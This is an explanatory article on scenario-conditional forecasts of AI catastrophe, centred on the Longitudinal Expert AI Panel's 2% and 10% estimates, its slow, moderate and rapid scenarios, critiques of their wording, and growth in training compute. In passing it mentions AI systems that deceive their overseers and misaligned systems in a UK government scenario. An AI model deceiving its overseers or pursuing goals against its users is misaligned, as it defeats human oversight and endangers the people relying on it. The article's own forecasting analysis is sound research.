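# Slow and rapid AI progress scenarios and forecasts of catastrophic risk

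## What scenario-based risk forecasts are

In May and June 2026, the AI experts on a standing forecasting panel estimated how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Both figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They are scenario-conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that hold only if a described scenario comes true. Slow progress here means, roughly, that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Estimating the overall probability of an AI catastrophe also requires the probability of each scenario, which is a separate forecast with its own difficulties.

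In these surveys, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. With a world population of a little over 8 billion, that means more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the usual estimates for the Second World War. Other surveys use a much lower threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which a catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts in that study gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Those figures are not directly comparable with the other panel's 10% by 2100, because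 the two panels were answering different questions. The threshold matters just as much within a single panel. The experts who gave the 2% and 10% figures also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

### Conditional probability, and why a panel would use it

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Take a commuter who keeps a record of 100 winter mornings. Snow fell on 20 of them, and she was late on 8 of those 20. On the other 80 she was late 4 times. Her chance of being late given snow is 8 in 20, or 40%; given no snow it is 4 in 80, or 5%. Over the whole winter it is 12 in 100. In symbols, with L for lateness and S for snow:

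P(L | S) = P(L and S) / P(S) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.40

Of these numbers, the overall 12% is the least likely to hold in another winter, because it also depends on how often it snows. If snow falls on half the mornings next winter, the overall chance rises to 22.5% (half of 40% plus half of 5%), even if both conditional figures stay the same. And if two colleagues disagree about how often she will be late, you can't tell from their overall numbers whether they disagree about the weather or about the trains.

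The main reason to condition a forecast of AI risk on a scenario is that an overall estimate combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about what would follow if it could. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate, with no scenario attached, as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A reader cannot tell whether these low numbers reflect doubt about AI progress or confidence that the world would cope with it.

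Forecasts made under specific scenarios can show why experts disagree, which a single overall forecast from each person cannot. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast growth and employment, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but the range of plausible outcomes was wider under the rapid scenario. The experts' disagreement about the long run came more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI would improve. These results concern GDP and jobs, and may not carry over to catastrophic risk.

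There is also a practical reason to build forecasting questions around conditions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, recommend this approach because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer little about whether a given action would change that chance.

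But a conditional forecast is not a causal one, a weakness that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists among the field's open problems. Suppose snowy mornings tend to fall in flu season, when train crews are short of staff. Clearing the snow would then not bring the commuter's chance of being late down to 5%, because crews would still be out with the flu. Similarly, a world that reaches rapid AI progress by 2030 probably also has fiercer competition between AI companies, lighter regulation, or heavier military spending on AI, and some of the extra risk may come from those. So the gap between 2% and 10% does not measure how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

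Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because they can't be tested if the condition isn't met. A prediction market has to refund everyone's money on a conditional question when this happens. In a survey, at most one of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios will turn out to be the best description of 2030, so the forecasts for the other two will never be tested.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

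The 2% and 10% catastrophe estimates come from the ninth survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025, surveys it about once a month, and plans to continue for at least three years. Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three waves: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of them were in the top 2% of a geopolitical contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The third group is about 1,400 members of the American public, mainly people who had participated diligently in the institute's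 earlier research.

The experts who answer LEAP's monthly surveys about AI are not a random sample of the field. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 14% of the people the institute invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were under-represented, making up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented kinds of respondent and found that their headline results barely changed. However, they checked only the first three waves, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. Views on catastrophe may well differ more between these groups.

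Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The prizes are based on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The prizes can improve forecasts that resolve in 2027 but can do very little for those that resolve in 2100. As a partial remedy, the institute identifies who does well on the short-range questions and then looks at what those people believe about the long range.

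Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can also repeat a question and see how their answers change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of asking twice, nine months apart, how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Forecasters assigned probabilities to levels on a scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

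Those are means, while the 2% and the 10% are medians, and the difference is worth a moment. The median is the middle answer when one lines all the answers up in order. If five forecasters give 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%, the median is 2% and the mean is 12.7%. A median therefore hides a worried minority, and a mean can be little more than that minority's opinion. LEAP reports medians for most questions. It reports means where each person has divided 100% among several options, because medians need not add up. Imagine three forecasters who split their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as follows (the numbers are invented):

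| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 36.7% | 30% | 100% |

With the medians, 30% of the probability has simply gone missing.

Panelists also write a rationale for each forecast, and the institute gives prizes for the best ones. These total 1.7 million words for the first three waves, including over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. The researchers read the rationales to learn which mechanisms forecasters have in mind and where optimists and pessimists disagree. In the ninth wave, for example, both groups agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into action before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

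The Forecasting Research Institute has since applied the same method to other questions. For the tenth wave, its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of US life expectancy in 2100 as 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. AI models now make such forecasts too. In the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of models estimates catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. These conditional estimates call for some caution, because in the institute's tests about a year earlier, AI models did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten.

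LEAP's forerunner was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast long-run dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. On the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both clearly beat a sample of the educated public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, which weakens the case for relying on such groups to estimate the probability of the rapid scenario.

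### Compute, algorithms and capability

LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. They don't give growth rates for the inputs that would produce those capabilities, so a forecaster judging whether a scenario is plausible has to supply them. Arguments about plausibility rely mostly on two inputs.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs fit the training data better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. "Compute" alone often has a wider sense. Sarma and colleagues use it for all the processing power and hardware needed to develop and run AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance because methods have improved. If a given test score took 100 units of compute in a base year and a better method reaches it with 25, algorithmic efficiency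 has risen fourfold.

Effective compute is the product of the two:

E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. A developer who spends ten times as many operations, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. Yearly growth multiplies in the same way, so that if C tripled every year and A doubled, E would grow sixfold a year. (These rates are for illustration only.)

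AI systems become more capable with more compute, which lets developers train larger models on more data, and with better methods, which get more out of each operation. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along fairly smooth curves, called scaling laws, as compute rises. Sarma and colleagues count these laws, along with trends in compute and investment, among the inputs that have real predictive value. The link from lower prediction error to practical abilities, such as running a laboratory or repairing an unfamiliar dishwasher, is weaker and more complicated, so two people can agree about effective compute in 2030 and still disagree about which scenario it will bring.

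### What "speed" can mean

The "speed of AI" can mean how capable systems are by a certain date, how fast they improve, or how quickly people and firms adopt them. LEAP's scenarios specify only how capable systems are by the end of 2030.

The scenarios do not specify the rate of improvement. AI could improve steadily from 2025 to the rapid scenario's level, or stall until 2029 and then leap to it, and both would count as rapid. The two paths are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Forecasters in the ninth wave argued that fast progress is risky because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and that argument applies much more strongly to a leap in 2029. The scenarios also do not specify what happens after 2030. Slow progress up to 2030 could be followed by very fast progress by 2035, and the 2% forecast has to cover seventy years of such possibilities.

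The scenarios also leave open how widely AI is adopted. Karger and colleagues, whose survey used similar scenarios, told forecasters that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay real-world use. They counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a human, which removes some obstacles to adoption but not all. A large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, shows how wide the gap between capability and adoption can be. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while its median for the full automation of labour, which requires firms to put the machines to use, was 2116.

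Only some catastrophic risks depend on wide adoption of AI. Power grids and hospitals must first come to rely on AI before its failures can disrupt them, but a single very capable system could help someone make a weapon without being widely adopted.

### The steps of a forecast

Someone who wants to produce a figure like the 10%, or to judge one, has this work to do, more or less in this order:

1. Describe slow, moderate and rapid progress precisely enough that people in 2030 could say which description fits best.
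2. Choose growth rates for training compute and algorithmic efficiency that could plausibly lead to each.
3. Decide how far AI systems will speed up AI research themselves, since this could raise the growth rates from step 2.
4. Give each scenario a probability.
5. Estimate the chance of catastrophe within each scenario.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall figure, and test how much the ratio between the rapid and slow figures depends on the earlier choices.

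The descriptions in step 1 come from LEAP, and the estimates in step 5 come from its panel. LEAP's scenario text includes neither the growth rates in step 2 nor the acceleration in step 3, so anyone who uses them adds assumptions that the panel never endorsed.

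## Describing slow, moderate and rapid progress

Murphy and colleagues wrote LEAP's three scenarios for the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025. Each is about four paragraphs of examples of what AI can do by the end of 2030. The table summarizes these examples by domain.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. Breakthroughs come from human-run labs. | Automated labs with human assistants make fast advances in solar cells or fusion components, though none is revolutionary. | Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months, and produce things like tailored cancer cures. |
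| Freelance software work | Handles about half of the jobs that take an experienced human 8 hours. | Handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days. | No human freelancer does better. |
| Creative work | Writes decent short stories; novels need heavy rewriting. Makes a 3-minute song as good as a major-label release. | Writes a novel that a publisher would release after normal editing. Makes a 5-minute song as good as the labels' best. | Writes a novel of Pulitzer quality and turns it into a film. Makes an album fit to win the top Grammy. |
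| Office and service work | Matches a competent assistant on clear tasks of up to an hour. Resolves most customer complaints. | Runs projects lasting several days. Could replace nearly all of a customer service team. | No human does better in customer service, paralegal or administrative work. Runs a film studio as well as a very good CEO. |
| Driving | Better than in 2025, but no car can drive everywhere a human can. | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. | Robotaxis also drive off-road and are 99.9% safer than human drivers. |
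| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help. | Do the same in any US home, without help, as fast and reliably as most people. | Work in any home in the world, beat most people at the chores, and fix the plumbing. |
| Factory robots | Do specific, repetitive precision work. | Switch between tasks without much reprogramming. | Do the full range of tasks, including the most dexterous. |

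Software is the easiest domain to compare across the scenarios because its descriptions contain numbers. If a working day is 8 hours, jobs in the moderate scenario are five times as long as those in the slow scenario. AI succeeds at half of the jobs in the slow scenario and almost all of those in the moderate one. The rapid scenario has no limit on job length.

Driving has the most exact definition. The scenarios refer to "level 5", the top of the car industry's automation scale, which a footnote for panelists defined as a car that can handle any road and any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could. Level 4 cars also drive themselves, but only within limits, such as a particular city. In May 2025, Waymo was the only company offering level 4 rides to the US public, and it ran them in Phoenix and San Francisco. The slow scenario would therefore still fit a 2030 in which every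 large American city has robotaxis, as long as each fleet stays inside its boundaries. The rapid scenario is far more demanding. If its "99.9% safer" refers to crashes, robotaxis would have one crash for every thousand that human drivers have over the same distance.

AI abilities don't advance evenly from one scenario to the next. Driving advances most between the slow and moderate scenarios, when self-driving cars that can go anywhere first appear. Research advances most between the moderate and rapid scenarios, when AI goes from improving solar cells to doing years of work in weeks. The advance in research probably matters most for catastrophic risk, because a system that can design a bespoke cancer cure also has a good deal of the biological knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

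### The wording in the ninth wave

Panelists gave the 2% and 10% catastrophe estimates almost a year after the first survey, and the scenario descriptions could have changed in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave does not reprint the descriptions, but its one-line paraphrases of the slow and rapid scenarios fit the 2025 text, as does the short version that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. These summaries show no sign of a substantial rewrite, though small changes are possible.

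The paraphrase of the rapid scenario, in which AI rivals the best humans even at physical tasks, describes slightly more capable AI than the original does. In the 2025 text, household robots only have to beat "most humans" at the chores. Someone who had only the paraphrase in mind might picture a more advanced world and estimate a higher risk.

Even if the wording of the scenarios stayed the same, what they implied about future progress changed as AI improved. In mid-2025 the slow scenario described five and a half years of modest progress. By mid-2026 part of that progress had already happened, so a forecaster who assumes the slow scenario has to imagine a sharper slowdown from then on.

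### Rules for reading the scenarios

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so one system that can do a task cheaply and reliably enough is sufficient to meet a description. A model that its developer withholds from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026, would count if panelists knew what it could do. Different systems can also meet different descriptions, such as one model that excels at coding and another that excels at songwriting. Only a few examples require one system to do several kinds of work, such as the agent in the rapid scenario that writes a novel, adapts it for the screen and negotiates both contracts.

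This matters for risk because a collection of narrow tools and one general agent could both fit much of the same scenario, but the general agent is much closer to what people have in mind when they worry about losing control of AI.

The rule on cost is ambiguous. The computing cost of a task may not exceed the salary of a suitable 2025 professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour and needs 8 hours for a job that AI finishes in 10 minutes. If "the same amount of time" means the programmer's 8 hours, the AI may use $400 of computing. If it means the AI's 10 minutes, the limit is $8.33. The wording fits the $8.33 limit better, but most people would probably assume the $400 one, because a client compares the prices of finished jobs.

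The AI must also be about as reliable as people who did the task professionally in 2025. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as professionals get better with AI tools. But the rule is hard to reconcile with parts of the slow scenario, where AI produces "mediocre creative content" and household robots need occasional help that a professional housekeeper would not. The sensible reading is that the specific description applies wherever it sets a lower standard, and the general rule applies everywhere else.

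Finally, panelists choose the scenario that matches best overall. Murphy and colleagues expected uneven progress, and told panelists to choose even if some capabilities had moved slowly and others quickly. In December 2030 the institute will ask the panel which scenario "best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date". If LEAP no longer exists by then, the institute will recruit a replacement panel of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. Until then, panelists forecast what share of that future panel will choose each scenario, which isn't quite the same as giving each scenario a probability.

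The instructions contain no weights for the domains. In a hypothetical 2030, AI matches the rapid description in research and software, the moderate one in creative and office work, and only the slow one in driving and robotics. A panelist who averages across the rows of the table would choose moderate, while one who thinks research matters more than everything else combined would choose rapid. Both would be following the instructions. The panel could easily label this world moderate because robotics had progressed slowly, even though it might carry most of the rapid scenario's danger from cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

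### What the descriptions leave out

The scenarios don't give growth rates for compute and algorithms or explain why progress was slow or fast. Slow progress by 2030 could result from a chip shortage, a treaty or a dead end in research. All of these would fit the same description, but the resulting worlds would differ in how dangerous they are and how long progress is likely to stay slow.

The descriptions also omit much that a catastrophe forecaster would want to know, including how many companies or countries control the best systems and whether those systems reliably do what people ask. They don't cover the abilities that worry risk researchers most, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons or deceiving overseers. Panelists have to infer these details from examples about novels, cancer cures and dishwashers. When two panelists give very different risks for the rapid scenario,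 part of the gap may come from their different assumptions about what was left out.

It makes sense to leave some of this out, though. If the rapid scenario included AI systems that deceive their overseers, forecasters might give a high estimate of catastrophe because of the deception rather than the rapid progress.

### Is the slow scenario too ambitious?

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer called Yarrow, argues that the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. AI does not stall in any of the three scenarios panelists could choose from. Yarrow would have made the slowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly until 2031.

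Part of the complaint is about anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a reference point they have just seen. If a survey's "slow" scenario already has fairly capable AI, a panelist who expects something between slow and rapid progress may come to see moderate progress as the middle of the range, when a longer scale would have put it near the top.

Connacher Murphy, the panel report's lead author, replied in the comments, noting that he was not giving the institute's official position. He argued that covering every possibility would take many more scenarios, and that people answer longer surveys less carefully. He said this question therefore deliberately favoured parsimony over completeness. Anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the best match, and LEAP's other questions, such as the one about AI's effect on society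 by 2040, cover a wider range. Murphy conceded that the report should have kept the words "best matching" when it presented the results.

He also mentioned that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Benjamin Tereick, a grantmaker who had recommended a major grant to the institute, nearly agreed, writing in the same discussion that most of the capabilities in the scenario seemed close to what existed in 2025. Another commenter found it "crazy" that anyone could think so, and suggested defining the slow scenario as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately how good AI already was. Murphy answered that the team had tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but that the extra length had drawbacks.

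The text doesn't support Yarrow's claim about AGI. For its eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system in the slow scenario fails half of the software jobs that take a human one day, can't write a novel without heavy human help, and rarely solves a difficult problem in a new way. It falls well short of AGI, although the scenario's cost limit is stricter than the AGI definition's, which lets a system cost up to five times as much as a human.

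Yarrow's argument about robots is stronger. In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), she pointed out that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was for a general household robot to arrive only in mid-2032, well after the scenario's deadline. As she acknowledged, the comparison isn't exact, because the Metaculus question has many conditions that the slow scenario lacks. A robot that slowly loads a dishwasher in a few modern homes, with someone nearby to help, should arrive earlier than one that meets the Metaculus criteria. Even so, it would be a real advance, and a forecaster could reasonably doubt that it will arrive by the deadline.

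The slow scenario is much less demanding in software. Respondents in the eighth wave also made forecasts about tests by METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. The median expert thought it as likely as not that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert at least 8 hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, which come with real clients and unclear instructions, but 80% is well above the slow scenario's 50%.

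Both complaints are partly right, but about different rows of the table. If AI had stopped improving at the end of 2025, the world would probably have met the slow description for much of the writing and assistant work, but fallen short of it for household robots. Murphy and colleagues seem to have intended something close to a standstill, since their executive summary describes slow progress as a plateau near current levels with few improvements. A world where AI stagnated would therefore be categorized as slow, even though the scenario doesn't describe it. Panelists estimating catastrophe in the slow scenario were probably picturing the world described in the text rather than a standstill.

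The slow scenario's missing floor, however, matters less for the risk estimates than the rapid scenario's missing ceiling. "Best matching" also places every world beyond the rapid scenario in the rapid category, including worlds with AI far more capable than the text describes. To take invented numbers, if a fifth of the slow category were really stagnation, with a 1% risk of catastrophe instead of 2%, the category's average risk would fall from 2% to 1.8%. If a fifth of the rapid category were worlds far beyond the text, with a 30% risk instead of 10%, its average would rise from 10% to 14%. The missing floor can lower the slow figure by at most two percentage points, but the missing ceiling could raise the rapid figure by much more.

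The scenarios' text alone isn't enough to determine whether they anchor people's forecasts. Tereick argued that a large effect would also have to produce a mismatch with answers to the survey's other questions, and he saw no sign of one. Yarrow correctly replied that the only way to find out is to ask the question in two versions and compare the answers. An institute with several hundred panelists could show half of them a scale that includes stagnation and see whether their forecasts are lower than the other half's.

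To show that wording can matter enormously, Yarrow cited an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey from 2023. When respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as one in some number, with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Murphy objected that this result shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, which is a different problem from how a survey describes its scenarios. That seems fair, but it makes the result a bigger concern for the catastrophe estimates than for the scenario descriptions.

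Yarrow also suspected that some people read a list of five skills as everything the AI can do, while others read it as a sample from thousands. A panelist who takes the list as complete will imagine a much less powerful "rapid" AI than one who takes it as a sample, and changing the floor of the scale would not resolve this difference.

### Other ways of drawing scenarios

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), varies how centralised AI development is as well as how fast it progresses. Progress is either fast, with AI-automated research driving rapid growth towards fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or gradual, with advances plateauing and giving way to narrower systems for particular uses. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several competing ones. CFG builds five core scenarios from these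 variables and gives each two possible endings.

This design has some of what LEAP's lacks. The gradual scenarios include the plateau that Yarrow wanted. The fast ones specify a cause, AI doing AI research, and a forecaster can judge whether it is plausible. The question of control could also matter a great deal to the risk, because a single dominant developer might have time to be careful but could also seize power, while several competing developers might cut corners on safety. A forecaster using LEAP's scenarios has to average over these possibilities implicitly.

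The disadvantage is that CFG's fast scenarios exclude other routes to rapid progress. For example, AI might reach the level of LEAP's rapid scenario by 2030 mainly because companies built enormous data centres, with automated research playing a small part. LEAP would count this as rapid progress, but it doesn't clearly fit any of CFG's scenarios.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also includes consequences in its scenarios. In "Take-Off", AI progress accelerates and misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those of the people using them, pose severe risks. Many workers lose their jobs while the economy grows strongly, and competition takes priority over safety. A chart rates the scenario on six dimensions, including high ratings for capability and displacement and low ratings for security, cooperation and distribution.

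A scenario like "Take-Off" is very useful to a minister who wants to know whether current policies would work in such a world. It works badly as the basis for a conditional forecast of catastrophe, because it assumes much of the answer by stipulating severe risks and neglected safety along with fast progress. If a panel gave "Take-Off" a 30% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, nobody could tell how much of the 30% came from fast progress and how much from the other assumptions.

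LEAP's approach is therefore the best of the three for estimating how risk depends on capability, even though its scenarios have the least narrative detail. To study control as well, a forecaster could combine each of LEAP's descriptions with CFG's centralised and decentralised cases. This would give six scenarios, each with its own catastrophe estimate, but the survey would be twice as long, so Murphy's point about tired respondents would fully apply.

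Someone eventually has to decide which scenario happened. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues advise tying scenarios to observable triggers, which are events that people can recognise when they occur, whatever they think about AI. LEAP's scenarios have few of these. Most of their sentences need some clarification before two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether they had come true.

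### Making a sentence resolvable

In the moderate scenario, for example, AI can tackle almost all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced human 5 days or fewer. "Tackle" might mean finishing a job or only attempting it, and "almost all" could mean 85% or 99%. This description also doesn't specify which jobs count, who qualifies as experienced, or who decides whether the work is good enough.

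LEAP's own narrower questions show how to close such gaps. For a question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Murphy and colleagues named the organisation whose reported scores would settle it. They arranged for at least three experts from outside the panel to step in if no credible scores were available, and allowed for adjusting or disqualifying a result if a model had seen the problems in training. The same approach turns the software sentence into something like this:

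> Before 1 January 2031, will one AI system complete at least 90% of a fixed, unpublished set of 400 software jobs? An independent body draws the jobs at random from those posted by clients on a named freelance marketplace in 2025 and finished in 40 hours or less by a freelancer with at least five years' experience. The system receives the client's original brief and no other human help. A job is complete if at least two of three professional reviewers, who don't know who did the work, would accept it. The computing for each job may cost no more than the client paid the freelancer. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, three experts from outside the panel will estimate the result from the best available evidence.

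Each detail is meant to prevent a possible dispute. Forty hours is five 8-hour days. The payment limit follows the generous reading of the cost rule. The jobs date from 2025 because by 2030 clients may be hiring humans only for work that AI gets wrong. AI's score on new jobs could then stay flat even if AI improved every year. The set stays unpublished so that developers can't train models on the answers.

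The number of jobs matters because a sample can mislead. If a system can really do 90% of such jobs, the standard error of its score on 400 of them is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, so its score will usually fall between 87% and 93%. With only 50 jobs the range would be roughly 82% to 98%, and a yes or no would depend heavily on luck.

Another forecaster might prefer a 95% bar to the 90% one used here. To check the 90% bar, the reviewers could also mark the freelancers' own work, mixed in with the AI's. If they rejected a tenth of the human work, a 90% bar would already require the AI to be as reliable as the professionals, which is more than "almost all" seems to mean.

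All this precision settles only one row of the table. Doing the same for the whole moderate scenario would take at least six more questions, and a rule for how many must come out as yes. Murphy defended the vaguer text on similar grounds, arguing that questions that are easier to resolve give a less complete picture of AI. But somebody who cares mainly about catastrophe doesn't need every row. They could write careful questions about research and software, and leave the part about dishwashers to the panel's judgement.

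## Choosing growth rates for compute and algorithms

A forecaster can judge how plausible each of LEAP's scenarios is by starting from recent growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency and estimating how much of that growth will continue until the end of 2030. Compute is easier to measure than algorithmic efficiency, and its growth is easier to imagine slowing because compute is so expensive.

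### Where the compute comes from

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, gives the same rate. If this rate held until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute.

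Developers have achieved this growth by running more chips at once, using better chips, and training for longer. The simplest way to do the accounts is in money:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49× a year. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year, close to the 5× that Epoch measures directly. Spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better chips for about a quarter, measured on a log scale because the two factors multiply. The chip gains are uneven, since performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

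The spending figure includes longer training runs, because a developer who uses the same chips for twice as long pays for twice as much chip time. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. This can't go on for long, since a rival who starts later with newer chips and methods can overtake a run that takes too long. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Growth of 5× a year would then fall to about 3.6×, unless developers made up the difference by adding chips faster.

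The evidence for the 5× trend is also weakest for the latest models, because developers disclose little about them. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it got more from scaling up post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text practises particular tasks and gets feedback. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again. Post-training had started as a small part of the compute budget, but once it was a large part, tripling it would almost triple the total.

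### What 5× a year would cost

Dividing a compute growth rate by 1.49 gives the required growth in spending. To double compute every year, a developer has to spend about 34% more each year, or 3.2 times as much after four years. Multiplying compute by five every year requires 3.4 times as much spending each year, or 127 times as much after four years.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If that annual budget grew 3.2-fold by late 2030, it would reach about $130 billion, which is easy to imagine. If it grew 127-fold, it would reach about $5 trillion, whereas the world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

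This assumes that training keeps the same share of the company's compute. The share could rise, since final training runs account for only a minority of developers' spending on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But shifting chips to training would give only a one-time increase.

### What could slow it down

So far, the leading developers have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled that year, while the world's tripled. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing 4× a year while the world's supply grew 3×, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% after five. From then on, they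 could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Continuing to grow 4× a year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which, according to the article, is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

On those numbers, the room to grow would last almost until LEAP's deadline. It would run out sooner if Google, Meta and xAI were expanding at the same pace. Progress would continue after that, because flat spending still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

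Growth in the world's supply of AI computing power has slowed too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, now makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase could reflect scarcity or simply more memory on each chip. New designs can still bring sudden jumps in supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled in one quarter of 2026.

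The chips also need buildings and electricity. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but the article projected that Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four or five years and open in late 2029 or 2030.

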